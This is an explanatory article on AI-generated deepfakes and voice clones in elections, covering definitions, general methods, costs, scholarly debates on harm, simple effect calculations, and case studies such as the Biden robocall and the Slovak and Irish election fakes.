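# AI forgeries, voice clones and misinformation in elections and courts: the threat to democracy and the proposed remedies

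## How AI forgeries are made and how they could affect an election

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing examples. It has been used to imitate real people since the late 2010s, and by the 2026 US midterm campaign, politicians of both major parties were publishing AI-made footage of their opponents. Voters, journalists and courts commonly treat recordings as evidence of what somebody said or did. Generative AI can now produce convincing recordings of things nobody said or did, and the question for elections is how much damage they cause.

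Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that AI generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from a Reddit forum in late 2017. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, built from a sample of it. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, miscaptioning or staging real material.

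### Where the definitions get difficult

Not all writers draw these lines in the same places. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technical literature, defines a deepfake partly by its effect. AI must have materially helped to make it, and it must be realistic enough "to create a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". A definition by content alone (a real person, shown saying or doing what they did not) usually gives the same answer, but the two definitions differ on parody.

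An advertisement from Ken Paxton's campaign in the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas showed a fake John Cornyn dancing happily with a Democratic congresswoman. Small text at the end described some of the video as satire, according to Dale's March 2026 CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. If deepfakes are defined by their content, the advertisement is one, with or without the text. If they are defined by the impression they leave, the answer depends on the viewer. Someone who follows Texas politics gets the joke, but someone who scrolls on before the final seconds may not. The content definition is easier to apply consistently, but a count based on it may include deepfakes that deceived no one.

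A harder case is an AI video of a candidate reading posts that he really wrote. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) published such a video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico, and said it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words". PolitiFact (2026) reported that the posts are real but the clips of him reading them are not. The video also shows him admiring the posts between readings, in remarks that Dale found no evidence he ever made. Even without those remarks it would be a deepfake, because Talarico never gave the reading shown and tone of voice can change how viewers understand a sentence.

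A genuine clip of a queue outside a polling station, reposted with the wrong year or town, involves no AI and is a cheapfake. Gazis and colleagues blur the distinction by counting real footage with deceptive narration as a type of deepfake. The distinction matters in practice because software that looks for traces of AI, or for a watermark (a signal that a generator builds into its output), will find neither in a real clip. A news photograph in which an editing tool has thinned out a crowd falls between a cheapfake and a deepfake. It is synthetic media if AI did the thinning, but it doesn't show any particular person saying or doing something they didn't.

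### Cloning a voice

A forger starts with a recording of the target speaking, which for a politician can be any interview or speech. A program called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a short list of numbers, the speaker embedding. Developers train the encoder to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of the same person produce similar numbers whatever the words. The forger then types the new text. A speech generator trained on many other voices uses the text and the embedding to predict how the sound should vary from moment to moment, and a program called a vocoder turns that prediction into audio. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes this sequence and a related method, voice conversion, in which the forger speaks the words and the software replaces his voice with the target's.

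Cloning a voice now takes much less recorded speech than it once did. According to Sun and colleagues, the earliest systems needed a large database of recordings for each new voice. Neural networks reduced that to a modest amount of speech and a round of retraining, and embeddings then made the retraining unnecessary. Willison (2024) noted with surprise that OpenAI built each of its preset voices from a 15-second sample, with no training on that speaker. *SPADE* (2026), which introduces a dataset of partly faked speech, puts the minimum at about three seconds.

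*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model from the company Zyphra that represents a voice as 192 numbers. The model took 6.1 million hours of speech to train, but users don't have to train it themselves because the company has released the trained version, which runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. An automatic voice-matching program scored its clones at 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker's sample, and scored other genuine recordings of the same people at 73.8. The developers had tuned the model partly to raise this score, so the comparison favors the clones. On recordings from everyday conditions, genuine speech still scored slightly higher, at 79.3 to the clones' 77.3.

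Sun and colleagues report that voice clones can go wrong because of noisy or very short samples, under-represented accents, and weak control of emotion and rhythm. They add that background noise in the sample can carry over into the fake. These problems are smaller when the target is a public figure with hours of clean audio online, and a telephone line will hide some of the remaining flaws.

### Swapping faces, moving lips and generating whole scenes

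*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026), a paper on detection, sorts video forgery techniques by how much of the picture they replace. Some change the person's identity, some change the movement of the face, and some change everything in the frame.

Face swapping puts one person's face onto footage of another while keeping the original pose, expression and lighting. The software finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes, and crops and straightens the region. In the classic design, an encoder then compresses the face into a code for expression and angle, and a decoder trained only on pictures of the target uses that code to build the target's face with the same expression and angle. Finally, the software blends the new face into the frame and matches the colours. Keeping the face steady from one frame to the next is the difficult part, and errors show up as flicker.

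According to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of how detectors make their decisions, early face-swap systems had to be trained separately for each person, but later ones work on people who weren't in the training data. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fakes for testing detectors, includes output from a tool that swaps faces on a live webcam stream with minimal effort from the user. A forger can therefore appear as someone else on a video call.

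Lip syncing keeps the person and setting in a video and redraws mainly the mouth to match a new soundtrack. By using a voice clone as the soundtrack, a forger can change only what a politician says in a real interview. *BabelFake* reports that traces of the original expression still remain visible and that objects in front of the face still cause errors. Portrait animation generates a whole talking performance from a reference portrait.

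Systems that generate clips from a written prompt need no original footage. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. Most of these systems are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to real material step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt. Until recently, a prompt could not control whose voice was heard in the clip, but *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that one small addition to an existing model, with fairly short extra training, was enough for it to produce speech in a voice taken from a brief recording.

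The price of AI video is falling quickly. On 5 November 2026 Google released a model that makes 15-second clips and cut the price by 30 per cent (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google Cloud had listed the previous version at $0.10 per second; the new rate is $0.07, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), so a full clip costs about a dollar. People can try some of the new features for free in two other Google products (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Chinese firms charge less. TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October 2026 article on the price war, lists one new model starting at 0.09 yuan per second, roughly one US cent, and another that makes 30-second clips.

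At Google's rate, 85 seconds of footage, the length of the Talarico video, would cost about $6, or $60 if the maker kept only one take in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many tools for making harmful synthetic content are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. Some commercial services refuse requests, as the image generator Midjourney did for pictures of the 2024 US presidential candidates, but a company cannot refuse a request to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Reaching an audience still costs money. The totals in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) work out to more than $470,000 per advertisement, and generating the pictures can account for very little of that.

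### Four routes to harm

The most familiar worry is that a fake will mislead voters about a candidate or an issue. Before the 2024 British general election, for instance, a deepfake showed the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promising to send 18-year-olds to war zones as part of their national service, and it drew more than 40,000 views. The view count is weak evidence that the video cost him votes. For that to happen, viewers must have believed it, or at least thought worse of him because of it, kept that impression until polling day and voted differently as a result. If those who believed it already opposed him, it cost him no votes. Good evidence would show a shift in opinion among people who might have voted either way, and how many of them the video reached.

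A forgery about when, where or whether to vote can succeed with much less persuasion than one meant to change a voter's choice of candidate, because it only has to confuse the voter for a day. In 2024 a consultant working for a rival Democratic campaign commissioned a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, and automated calls used it to urge New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The recording and call logs prove the attempt, but proving harm would require turnout data. American voter files record who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can in principle compare people who received such a call with similar people who did not.

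Some forgeries target the people who run elections or stand in them, and may be meant for only one person. Someone could use a cloned voice to order a polling-place manager to close early. Before Bangladesh's 2024 election, deepfakes circulated showing one woman from the opposition in a bikini and another in a swimming pool. The evidence to look for in impersonation cases is the message and a record of what the recipient did next. For intimidation, it is testimony from candidates and election workers who withdrew or kept quiet, ideally with a comparison to colleagues who were not targeted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that embarrassment or fear of further harm discourages victims of AI-enabled abuse from reporting it, so counts of known cases are probably too low.

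AI forgeries can weaken trust in true evidence even if no forgery fools anyone. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend, and voters may begin to doubt genuine recordings without any prompting. A politician's denial does not show that voters believed it. A study would provide evidence of harm if it found that people who heard such a denial, or had recently seen deepfakes, disbelieved authentic recordings more often than comparable people who had not. Surveys that find falling trust in the news are weaker evidence, since trust can fall for many other reasons.

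### How researchers measure effects

In a randomised experiment, researchers might recruit 2,000 people, show a deepfake of a candidate to a random half and an unrelated clip to the rest, and then ask everyone to rate the candidate. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a clear difference in the ratings can be attributed to the video. If people chose what to watch, those who already disliked the candidate might click on the deepfake more often, and their dislike would look like an effect of the fake. These experiments are less realistic than an election because participants watch at the researchers' request, usually answer within minutes, and see no rebuttal from an opposing campaign.

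In an observational count, researchers record what happened without intervening, as Ridout and Franz did with AI-generated advertisements. Counts show how common something is and who does it, but they miss fakes that nobody recognised or that circulated in private messages. They also cannot show on their own how an advertisement affected voters. For example, if a campaign spends most where its candidate is in trouble, a simple comparison would make its advertisements look harmful to its own side.

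Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally spread around the average. The calculation is:

effect = (average of the group that saw the fake − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate a candidate from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the fake lowers the average from 50 to 45. The effect is −5 ÷ 25, or −0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fake now gives the same rating as the 42nd person out of 100 in the comparison group, counting up from the lowest rating. The shift is real, but the two groups' ratings still mostly overlap. In a more polarised electorate with a standard deviation of 40, the same five-point drop would be an effect of only −0.125.

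Any such figure also has a margin of error due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is about 0.09 standard deviations either way, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a true effect of 0.05. A finding of "no effect" therefore means little without its margin of error.

A change in ratings does not convert directly into votes. For yes-or-no outcomes such as turnout, researchers report effects in percentage points, which are easier to compare with an election result. If a false phone call reached 10,000 people who meant to vote and lowered their turnout by two points, it would remove 200 votes, which is enough to decide a close council race but far too few to matter in most national races.

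## Arguments for and against expecting serious harm

Around 2018, lawyers and philosophers began predicting what deepfakes would do to democracy, before there were many political deepfakes to study. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the research, notes that much of the writing on harm is speculative. The better arguments still deserve attention because they address questions that counting deepfakes can't answer, such as why people trust recordings and what keeps most false stories from spreading.

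### The early legal warning

The American law professors Chesney and Citron made the best-known early case for alarm in *Deep Fakes* (2018). They argued that machine learning was making forged audio and video more realistic and harder to detect, and that the technology would spread to unskilled as well as skilled users. They thought public debate was poorly prepared to cope because it already suffered from "truth decay". They expected forgers to interfere in elections, among other abuses, and coined the term "liar's dividend".

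Their claims about the technology have held up well, but critics dispute that cheap, high-quality forgeries will change many votes. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, doubts that deepfake technology is particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. A voter who sees a video of a candidate confessing to a crime may doubt it for reasons unrelated to picture quality, for example because no broadcaster is reporting it.

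The two harms also limit each other to some extent, because a public suspicious enough to accept false denials is harder to fool with a fake. Both can still happen at once if people believe whatever suits their own side.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the greater danger is that people will come to distrust all recordings. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and Rini thinks it is reasonable to trust a stranger's account largely because someone who regularly passes on falsehoods gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Recordings strengthen this deterrent. Sometimes a tape exposes a lie directly, as when Richard Nixon's own recording system captured him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, people tell the truth because they might have been recorded.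 James Comey, the FBI director whom Donald Trump fired in 2017, knew that a president had secretly taped his office before, so he had a strong reason to describe his conversations with Trump accurately.

Recordings give speakers a reason to be careful because people treat them differently from testimony. A painting is only as reliable as the painter's honesty and skill, whereas a photograph is more like seeing the thing for yourself. Rini argues that once fakes are common, a recording becomes one more person's word. She expects this change to come through public disputes she calls "backstop crises", in which a politician dismisses a damaging tape as a deepfake, experts argue over it for days and opinion splits by party. After a few of these, anyone facing a damaging tape can call it a deepfake, so speakers have less reason to be careful.

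One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can mislead, and they still mostly trust one another. Rini replies that video has served as a check on photographs, because critics ask for the footage when a still looks suspicious. Until recently, it was also hard to fake a second recording on demand. In 2016, Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Today, a campaign could call both of them deepfakes. Rini adds that even if people should never have trusted recordings so much, nobody alive has practice doing without them.

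Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings have always worked like instruments such as thermometers, not like eyesight. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on strangers who designed and maintain it, and a viewer relies in the same way on the people who film, edit and publish. News photographs are trustworthy because the profession treats manipulation as misconduct and punishes it. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules of that practice, but so do misleading edits and old clips with false captions. In his view, deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence it is.

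Some history supports his view. After the fall of the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its atrocities made by putting communards' heads on actors' bodies. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". American newspapers curbed faking largely by changing their own standards, as reporters and then news photographers built a professional identity around facts and began to use "fake" as an insult.

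Habgood-Coote described most deepfakes as unconvincing and said that good ones took large image sets and real skill, which was fair at the time but isn't now. The newspaper precedent is a bigger problem for his argument, because it depended on employers and colleagues who could punish a faker. An anonymous account has neither, and the NRSC published its Talarico deepfake under its own name. If trust in recordings depends on social rules, it matters a good deal whether prominent people can break them without being punished. Habgood-Coote might well agree, since he also sees reasons for pessimism and objects mainly to treating a social problem as a technological one.

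Rini was writing about effects perhaps five or ten years away, so enough time has passed to test her prediction. The closest tests are experiments on whether denials make people doubt true recordings, but these can't show whether politicians have become less careful about what they say.

### How much a video tells the viewer

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, made a related argument that allows for degrees. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about something to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of that thing. For example, a smoke alarm that also goes off when somebody makes toast carries less information about fires.

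Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the mayor takes bribes. If she does, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of it comes out. If she doesn't, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone releases a convincing fake. Once a video has appeared, the probability that she takes bribes is:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.98

If forgers target 10 per cent of honest mayors instead of 0.1 per cent, the probability that the mayor took the bribe, given the video, falls to 0.36. Skyrms measures information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. By this measure, the video's information about the bribery drops from 3.3 bits to 1.8. A genuine video would be as clear as before, but a voter who saw it would now think the mayor was probably honest. In the worst case, Fallis told Axios for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019),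 a video would be no better as proof than a drawing.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a direct reply to Fallis, accepts that false positives may become more common but argues that the threat to images as evidence remains negligible. The calculation above suggests how both could be true, because the rate of fakes varies by source. If a broadcaster checks its footage so well that it would air a fake of an honest mayor only once in a thousand cases, its videos still justify 98 per cent confidence, whatever is circulating on social media. Clips from unknown sources are the ones that lose value as evidence. Some of these are important, such as the smartphone videos of police brutality that Rini mentions, which let Black Americans confront a disbelieving public. A bystander with a phone has no reputation that would give viewers a reason to trust the footage.

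Philosophers also disagree about whether rare fakes matter. In a standard puzzle, a driver sees a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been wrong. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this reasoning to video. If knowledge depends on how easily a clip could have been fake, knowledge from videos is threatened even when the odds of meeting a sophisticated fake are low. Going by the odds alone avoids that result but implies that a lottery player knows before the draw that his ticket will lose. The odds are probably the more useful guide for a voter deciding whether to believe a clip.

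### Supply, demand and attention

The harm fakes do to elections also depends on how many voters they reach and persuade. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already abundant online and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average user consumes very little of them. A small, active group consumes most of them. These are often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, who could find stories to suit them long before generative AI. People's attention is also limited, so most additional misinformation will go unseen.

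They argue that more realistic fakes would change little, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and hardly ever see the fakes. AI can also improve reliable news. They write that AI would tip the balance toward misinformation only if it raised the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

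*Don't Panic Yet* (2025) restates the case after the 2024 elections and relies more on research into persuasion. It cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. If professional campaigns can barely change how people vote, forgers will probably struggle too. The comparison is imperfect because advertisements usually say what voters expect from a campaign, while a forged confession would be news to anyone who believed it.

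In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the cost of forgery. They estimated what each deceptive item in their collection would have cost to make without AI, and the figure was never more than a few hundred dollars. Cheapfakes can serve the same purpose. For example, an editor made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting out the word "not". Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message, and that those people don't need a sophisticated forgery.

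A few hundred dollars is trivial for a national party, but it might deter someone with a grudge in a school board race. The magician who made the fake Biden call said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost a dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The demand argument also doesn't account for that call, which went to people who had not gone looking for political misinformation. *Don't Panic Yet* reasonably argues that the source of a message matters more than its quality, and that AI can do little to make a source more trusted. A voice clone gets around this by imitating someone people already trust.

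Deepfakes can also do damage among people who already agree with their message. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes in the 2024 campaign seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing false views of candidates. These effects would not show up as switched votes.

The sceptics' evidence from 2024 is also less complete than it looks. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report that they spent months on a database of AI in American political communication and found only 71 examples. Meta and Google label some AI-made political advertisements, but researchers couldn't filter the companies' archives by those labels and had to search them by hand. Brennen and colleagues consider it as rash to declare that misinformation is "not an AI problem" as it was to predict disaster.

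The demand argument is most convincing for national elections between well-known candidates. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may fit best where a race is close and polarised and the leading parties can reach voters equally well. *Don't Panic Yet* concedes that AI content could have more effect where little other information is circulating, which describes many local contests.

### What one fake could do to a result

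Imagine an electorate of 1,000,000 in which everyone votes for one of two main candidates. A fake reaches 200,000 people, 30 per cent of them believe it, and 2 per cent of the believers switch from one candidate to the other because of it:

200,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 1,200 votes

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 1,200 switches change the margin by 2,400 votes, or 0.24 percentage points. If the same 1,200 people stayed at home instead, the margin would change by only 1,200 votes. All these figures are invented, so it helps to vary them.

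| Assumption changed | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.24 points |
| 45 per cent believe the fake | 1,800 | 0.36 points |
| Everyone who sees it believes it | 4,000 | 0.80 points |
| It reaches 400,000 people | 2,400 | 0.48 points |
| Only 0.2 per cent of believers switch | 120 | 0.024 points |

AI has dramatically cut the cost of making a fake, but that cost isn't part of the calculation. AI affects the result mainly by making people more likely to believe the fake, and even perfect realism would raise the change in margin to only 0.8 points. Reach still depends on money, followers or luck, though networks of AI-run accounts might change that. How many people switch their vote depends on how loyal voters are, and 2 per cent may be far too high if the field experiments on campaigning are a good guide. Cheaper production allows more attempts, but ten fakes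 that reach the same people won't do ten times the damage of one.

A fake can also backfire. In the example, 140,000 people see it but don't believe it. If 1 per cent of them are annoyed enough to switch to the victim, the victim gains 1,400 votes and comes out 200 ahead.

Several of these numbers depend on when the fake appears. If it appears a month before polling day and a rebuttal wins back half of the switchers, the change in margin falls to 0.12 points. A fake released on the last evening leaves almost no time for a rebuttal, but it also has less time to spread, and some people will have already voted. If 40 per cent have voted and the fake reaches as many people as before, it switches 720 votes and moves the margin by about 0.14 points.

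The original 0.24 points would change the winner only if the victim would otherwise have won by fewer than 2,400 votes. Forgers can't know that in advance. If every result from a five-point win to a five-point loss is equally likely, the chance of the victim winning by that little is 0.24 ÷ 10, or 2.4 per cent. A forger who did this in 100 such races could expect to change two or three results, and would need to reach a fifth of the voters in every race.

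## What documented incidents show

Documented incidents can provide some facts about how far fakes spread and whether people believe them. Investigators can often find out who made a fake, roughly how many people received it and how quickly somebody exposed it. A handful of cases can't show how common such fakes are, especially as reporters tend to pick the striking ones. Nobody can rerun an election without the fake to see whether the result changes. In some cases, though, the margin was so large compared with the fake's known reach that the fake is very unlikely to have decided the result.

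### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and asked them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

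The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, text messages and an interview with the consultant behind it, Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because Biden is known for the word. He emailed it to a New Orleans magician on the Saturday morning and had two recordings, made with the commercial service ElevenLabs, 76 minutes later. The magician received $150. For the caller ID, Kramer searched campaign finance filings for the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, and had the calls display that person's number. A calling firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m.

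The spoofed number helped expose the scheme. One recipient rang it at about 6:17 p.m., while the calls were still going out, and ten more calls had come in by about eight o'clock. The treasurer left dinner to start warning voters and reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. The White House confirmed that day that the recording was fake. The public didn't learn who was responsible until the magician came forward a month later, on 23 February. Kramer admitted his part three days after that and said he had acted alone, to warn about AI. He had previously worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied any involvement.

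The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The fine was for the false caller ID, although the FCC had confirmed in February 2024 that its existing limits on artificial-voice calls cover AI voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had admitted making the calls, but his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not approved its date, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it. Biden had kept his name off the ballot, and the message never mentioned his name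 (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Those arguments would apply to few other elections, so the verdict is a poor guide to how similar charges would fare elsewhere.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success in a civil suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal didn't block their claims, which relied on different laws and needed a lower standard of proof. Two of the calling firms settled and acknowledged that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared in court, so in November 2025 a judge entered a default judgment, awarded each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he told reporters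 he would not pay the voters and that he has also refused to pay the FCC.

The judgment is a fairly weak precedent, though the League of Women Voters calls it a "critical" one. Because Kramer defaulted, the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and it assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act.

All three voters who sued had realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted. They are not a random sample, since people who were fooled may never have found out. The overall result is better evidence of the robocall's effect. Biden won as a write-in candidate with about 79,100 votes to Phillips's 24,400. If each of the 9,581 calls had kept a different Biden supporter at home, he would have lost fewer than 10,000 votes, and he won by nearly 55,000. The robocall therefore did not come close to deciding the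 primary, though it may have kept some people from voting.

### The recording released before Slovakia's election

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the usual example of an election supposedly decided by a deepfake. On 28 September, two days before the vote, a recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the election. People shared it as a video with a still image of the two of them. Whoever made it had added subtitles because the sound was poor.

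*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces the recording's spread almost hour by hour. Metadata suggest the file was created shortly after 10 a.m. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account, and the article traces it no further back. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at around 3 p.m., and the police issued a warning about an hour later. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 p.m. and published their findings shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook flagged the recording as false the same day. Any damage had mostly been done by then, in a few hours of sharing. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček's posts.

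The timing made the recording harder to rebut because Slovak law restricts media coverage of the campaign in the last two days before a vote. Šimečka and Tódová could deny the recording, but broadcasters could not discuss it freely. Nobody has established who made it. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the election for Šimečka's party. A Slovak interior ministry official noted the similarity but said he could not prove a connection.

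Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won by 23 per cent to 18, after exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that the fake had "swung" the election. The gap between the exit polls and the count isn't good evidence for this, though others treated it as such, because exit polls survey people who have just voted. Any votes the recording changed should have shown up in both. The gap points to a problem with the polling.

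De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that the polls were wrong because distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They explain his victory mainly by conditions that existed long before the fake recording, including widespread sympathy for Russia, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and very low trust in institutions. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Progressive Slovakia had an obvious motive to blame the recording, yet a press report held by the AI Incident Database quotes its vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, as saying that the party's own analysis showed it doing better than before among people who decided in the final days.

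The evidence that the recording swayed the election is thin. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* asserts that it played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters for Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative because the data were not available. A rough calculation also counts against a decisive effect. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so the recording would have had to make about 74,000 people switch between the two parties to change the result. That is about three-quarters of its known views, even if every view came from a different voter.

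That calculation leaves out copies in chain emails and private messages, which nobody could count. De Nadal and Jančárik give this as one reason not to dismiss the fake altogether. Another is that Slovaks trust the news so little that they probably consume more misinformation than people in the countries usually studied. De Nadal and Jančárik also note that well-known politicians shared the recording as real. Followers of Harabin who already expected a rigged election had little reason to wait for AFP.

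### The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Two years later, a much more convincing fake appeared online in Ireland, late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election. The video imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret" while a supporter called out "No, Catherine." An imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's opponent, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. Anyone who believed the video had no reason to vote, whichever candidate they preferred.

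Reports disagree on how long the AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting Ireland's presidential race stayed up. Art O'Leary, head of the Electoral Commission, said a colleague spotted it on the Tuesday night, his office reported it to Meta before midnight, and the account was gone when he got up at four, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*. He later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught it "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video was live for almost 12 hours and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after a newspaper got in touch. Perhaps different copies came down at different times. Facebook users viewed the video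 nearly 30,000 times and shared it almost 200 times.

Those views are unlikely to have affected the outcome. Connolly had led Humphreys by 38 per cent to 20 in a poll the week before, and she won by nearly half a million votes. Turnout was 45.8 per cent, up 1.9 points on the previous presidential election in 2018, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies elections. The video could still have kept some people at home, because turnout may have risen for other reasons. The candidates were different, and a campaign to spoil ballots had given some discontented people a reason to turn up.

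Platforms handled less alarming fakes unevenly. In *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, O'Brien and Culloty (2026) report that their monitoring group flagged 26 pieces of AI-made election content to the companies during the campaign, and that the companies removed or labelled half. YouTube quickly closed an account that had posted the Connolly video, but only labelled other realistic portrayals of candidates. TikTok removed several videos from one account but left up three others that were also plainly AI-made, including one of a politician in handcuffs. Most of the flagged material was poor, with unnatural movement or obvious sound faults. O'Leary said the Connolly video was the first sophisticated deepfake his commission had seen.

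### Calls and messages from a false Marco Rubio

The New Hampshire, Slovak and Irish fakes were meant for a mass audience, so strangers could check them and share what they found, but a voice message to one person gets no such scrutiny. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor had used AI-generated voice and text messages on the encrypted app Signal to contact at least five people: three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address.

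In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials since April to get into the accounts of other officials and their contacts. The impostors typically built some rapport and then sent a link, supposedly to move the conversation to another app. Once inside one official's account, they could use its contact list to find the next target.

An American official told the Associated Press that the Rubio messages were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. That is reassuring about these attempts, but known cases probably overrepresent failures, because a minister who is fooled may not know there is anything to report. The known messages had no apparent connection with an election, but similar ones could target a county election clerk, who has fewer security staff to call than a foreign minister does.

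### A staged Russian video of torn ballots

On 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the US presidential election, a video spread on X that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the envelopes and other materials were not genuine. The next day, the FBI and two other federal agencies attributed the video to Russian actors. Researchers at Clemson University linked the video to a Russian influence operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516.

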